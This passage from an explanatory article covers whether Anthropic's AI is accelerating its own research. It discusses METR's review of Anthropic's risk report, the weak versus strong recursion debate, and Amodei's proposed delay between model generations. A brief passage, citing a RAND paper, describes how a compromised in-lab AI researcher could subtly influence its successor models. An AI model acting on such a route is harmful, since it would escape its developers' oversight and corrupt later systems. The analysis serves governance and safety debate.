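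There are other reasons for caution. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed on some points.

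None of this suggests that METR's estimate is biased in a particular direction, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. An auditor of the fraud alarm would be in a similar position if the bank showed its test results to one person and published only that person's conclusion.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it by making two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

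The doubling refers to progress, not researcher productivity. A company could double its researchers' productivity and still progress less than twice as fast if its experiments had to wait for chips.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, so "less than two" is correct but not very informative.

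In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 but found no sustained doubling due to AI. On 9 November, the card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, said that it didn't meet the threshold either, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold.

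The two November statements are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it has observed, and the filing relies on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress. There is a good reason for this rule, since by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done, just as the bank learns about a fraud weeks after the payment. Anthropic admits that it has previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

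### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

An explosion requires a self-sustaining process, in which the extra progress from better AI tools produces tools good enough to raise the rate of progress again, and so on. Doubling the rate once isn't enough. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until new AI tools raise this to 20. If it then keeps rising by 20 points a year, the tools have given only one large boost.

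METR's main estimate compares one period with another, so it can't show which of these is happening. Anthropic's successive estimates of 1.5 and 1.7, followed by METR's 1.9, don't establish a rising trend, because they cover different sets of models and METR's confidence interval includes all three numbers. Another year of data would help much more than reanalyzing the same year.

In September, Tom Cunningham of METR and others judged the feedback not yet self-sustaining. METR's November study doesn't contradict this, because a company can progress twice as fast with AI's help and still need more staff, chips and money to keep accelerating.

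thezvi takes a more alarming view and says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. The same article quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and finds Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts assume that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work so far. That could be wrong, since companies naturally automate the easiest tasks first.

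Some evidence supports the alarming view, though. METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the study. Forecasters have underestimated the speedup too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

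The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of activities that could contribute to RSI. It finds that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, and that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

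Sarma and colleagues also identify figures that laboratories don't report systematically:

- how much of their research AI has automated
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs
- how far improvements in new models come from ideas that AI generated

The last of these would be especially useful. If AI mostly carries out human ideas faster, the supply of good human ideas may eventually limit progress. If the ideas also come from AI and get better with each generation, the feedback could be much stronger. METR's study covers some of this at one company, but little of what it found is public.

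Their paper also raises a more immediate concern. An AI system that does research inside a laboratory has access to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised the system could subtly influence later ones. That would be possible even if RSI in the strong sense never happened.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the debate confuses two processes. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. Ball says no technology has ever done this.

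Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks, following goals that managers have set. He also points out that Anthropic needs computing power to run its models as well as to train them. AI companies have greatly increased their spending on computing power since METR's baseline period. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI could therefore be described as a result of this higher spending, and the companies' budgets would limit how far it could go.

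Ball mentions other critics who go further, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. These critics questioned the study's rigour or noted that spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. Ball, Holtz and Krier all work for Anthropic's competitors, so they have an interest in how people interpret the result, though that doesn't make them wrong.

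Ball and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* distinguish weak from strong RSI differently. The paper calls RSI strong if the improvement mechanism itself has improved, so a laboratory whose researchers work faster with each new model might already qualify, even though people direct all the work. Ball would classify the same laboratory as weak for as long as people remained involved.

The growth equation doesn't depend on who chooses the tasks. Weak recursion could therefore also produce very fast growth if people didn't slow it down, and Ball agrees that it could bring faster progress than ever before over the next year or so. But if people kept doing, say, 20% of the work at today's speed, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only five times as fast. A company that wanted to go faster would have to reduce that share, so competition could gradually turn weak recursion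 into strong recursion without anyone deciding that it should.

Ball thinks people must keep practical control and supports laws to ensure it. He also favours audits, public reports of worrying incidents and placing outside evaluators in the largest AI companies. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because safety research relies on it. Companies use AI to monitor other AI systems, find security flaws and study how models work.

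Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the same facts but is much more worried. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and called for slower progress. Logan Kilpatrick of Google also said that month that the company was seeing "early signs" of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

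In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said that today's AI can't carry out full RSI, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, but may be able to in the near future. He and Ball agree that strong recursion hasn't happened and that companies shouldn't hand over control to AI. They disagree about whether to slow down before strong recursion becomes possible. Amodei's case is strongest if it could arrive quickly, because safety work that takes months would then have to start before anyone could prove it was necessary.

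### A waiting period between generations

Amodei proposes a delay between training a model and using it to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would give people time to study each model.

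In the growth equation, such a delay would prevent the doublings from getting ever shorter, provided each generation had to wait for the one before. A wait of 14 days would allow at most 26 generations a year, 60 days six, and 90 days four. With r at 1.5, growth could still be very fast, but it could no longer approach infinity in 41 months. In practice, the delay would be less effective, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If that model was nearly as good, they would lose very little time.

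The rule would also be hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work, although the same research can often make models more capable. It also objects that outsiders can't verify the company's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, because they never saw the original date. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

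Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving the job to a regulator instead. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers to deal with such rules. A waiting period also does little if it applies in only one country. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so two 90-day waits could use up most of a six-month lead.
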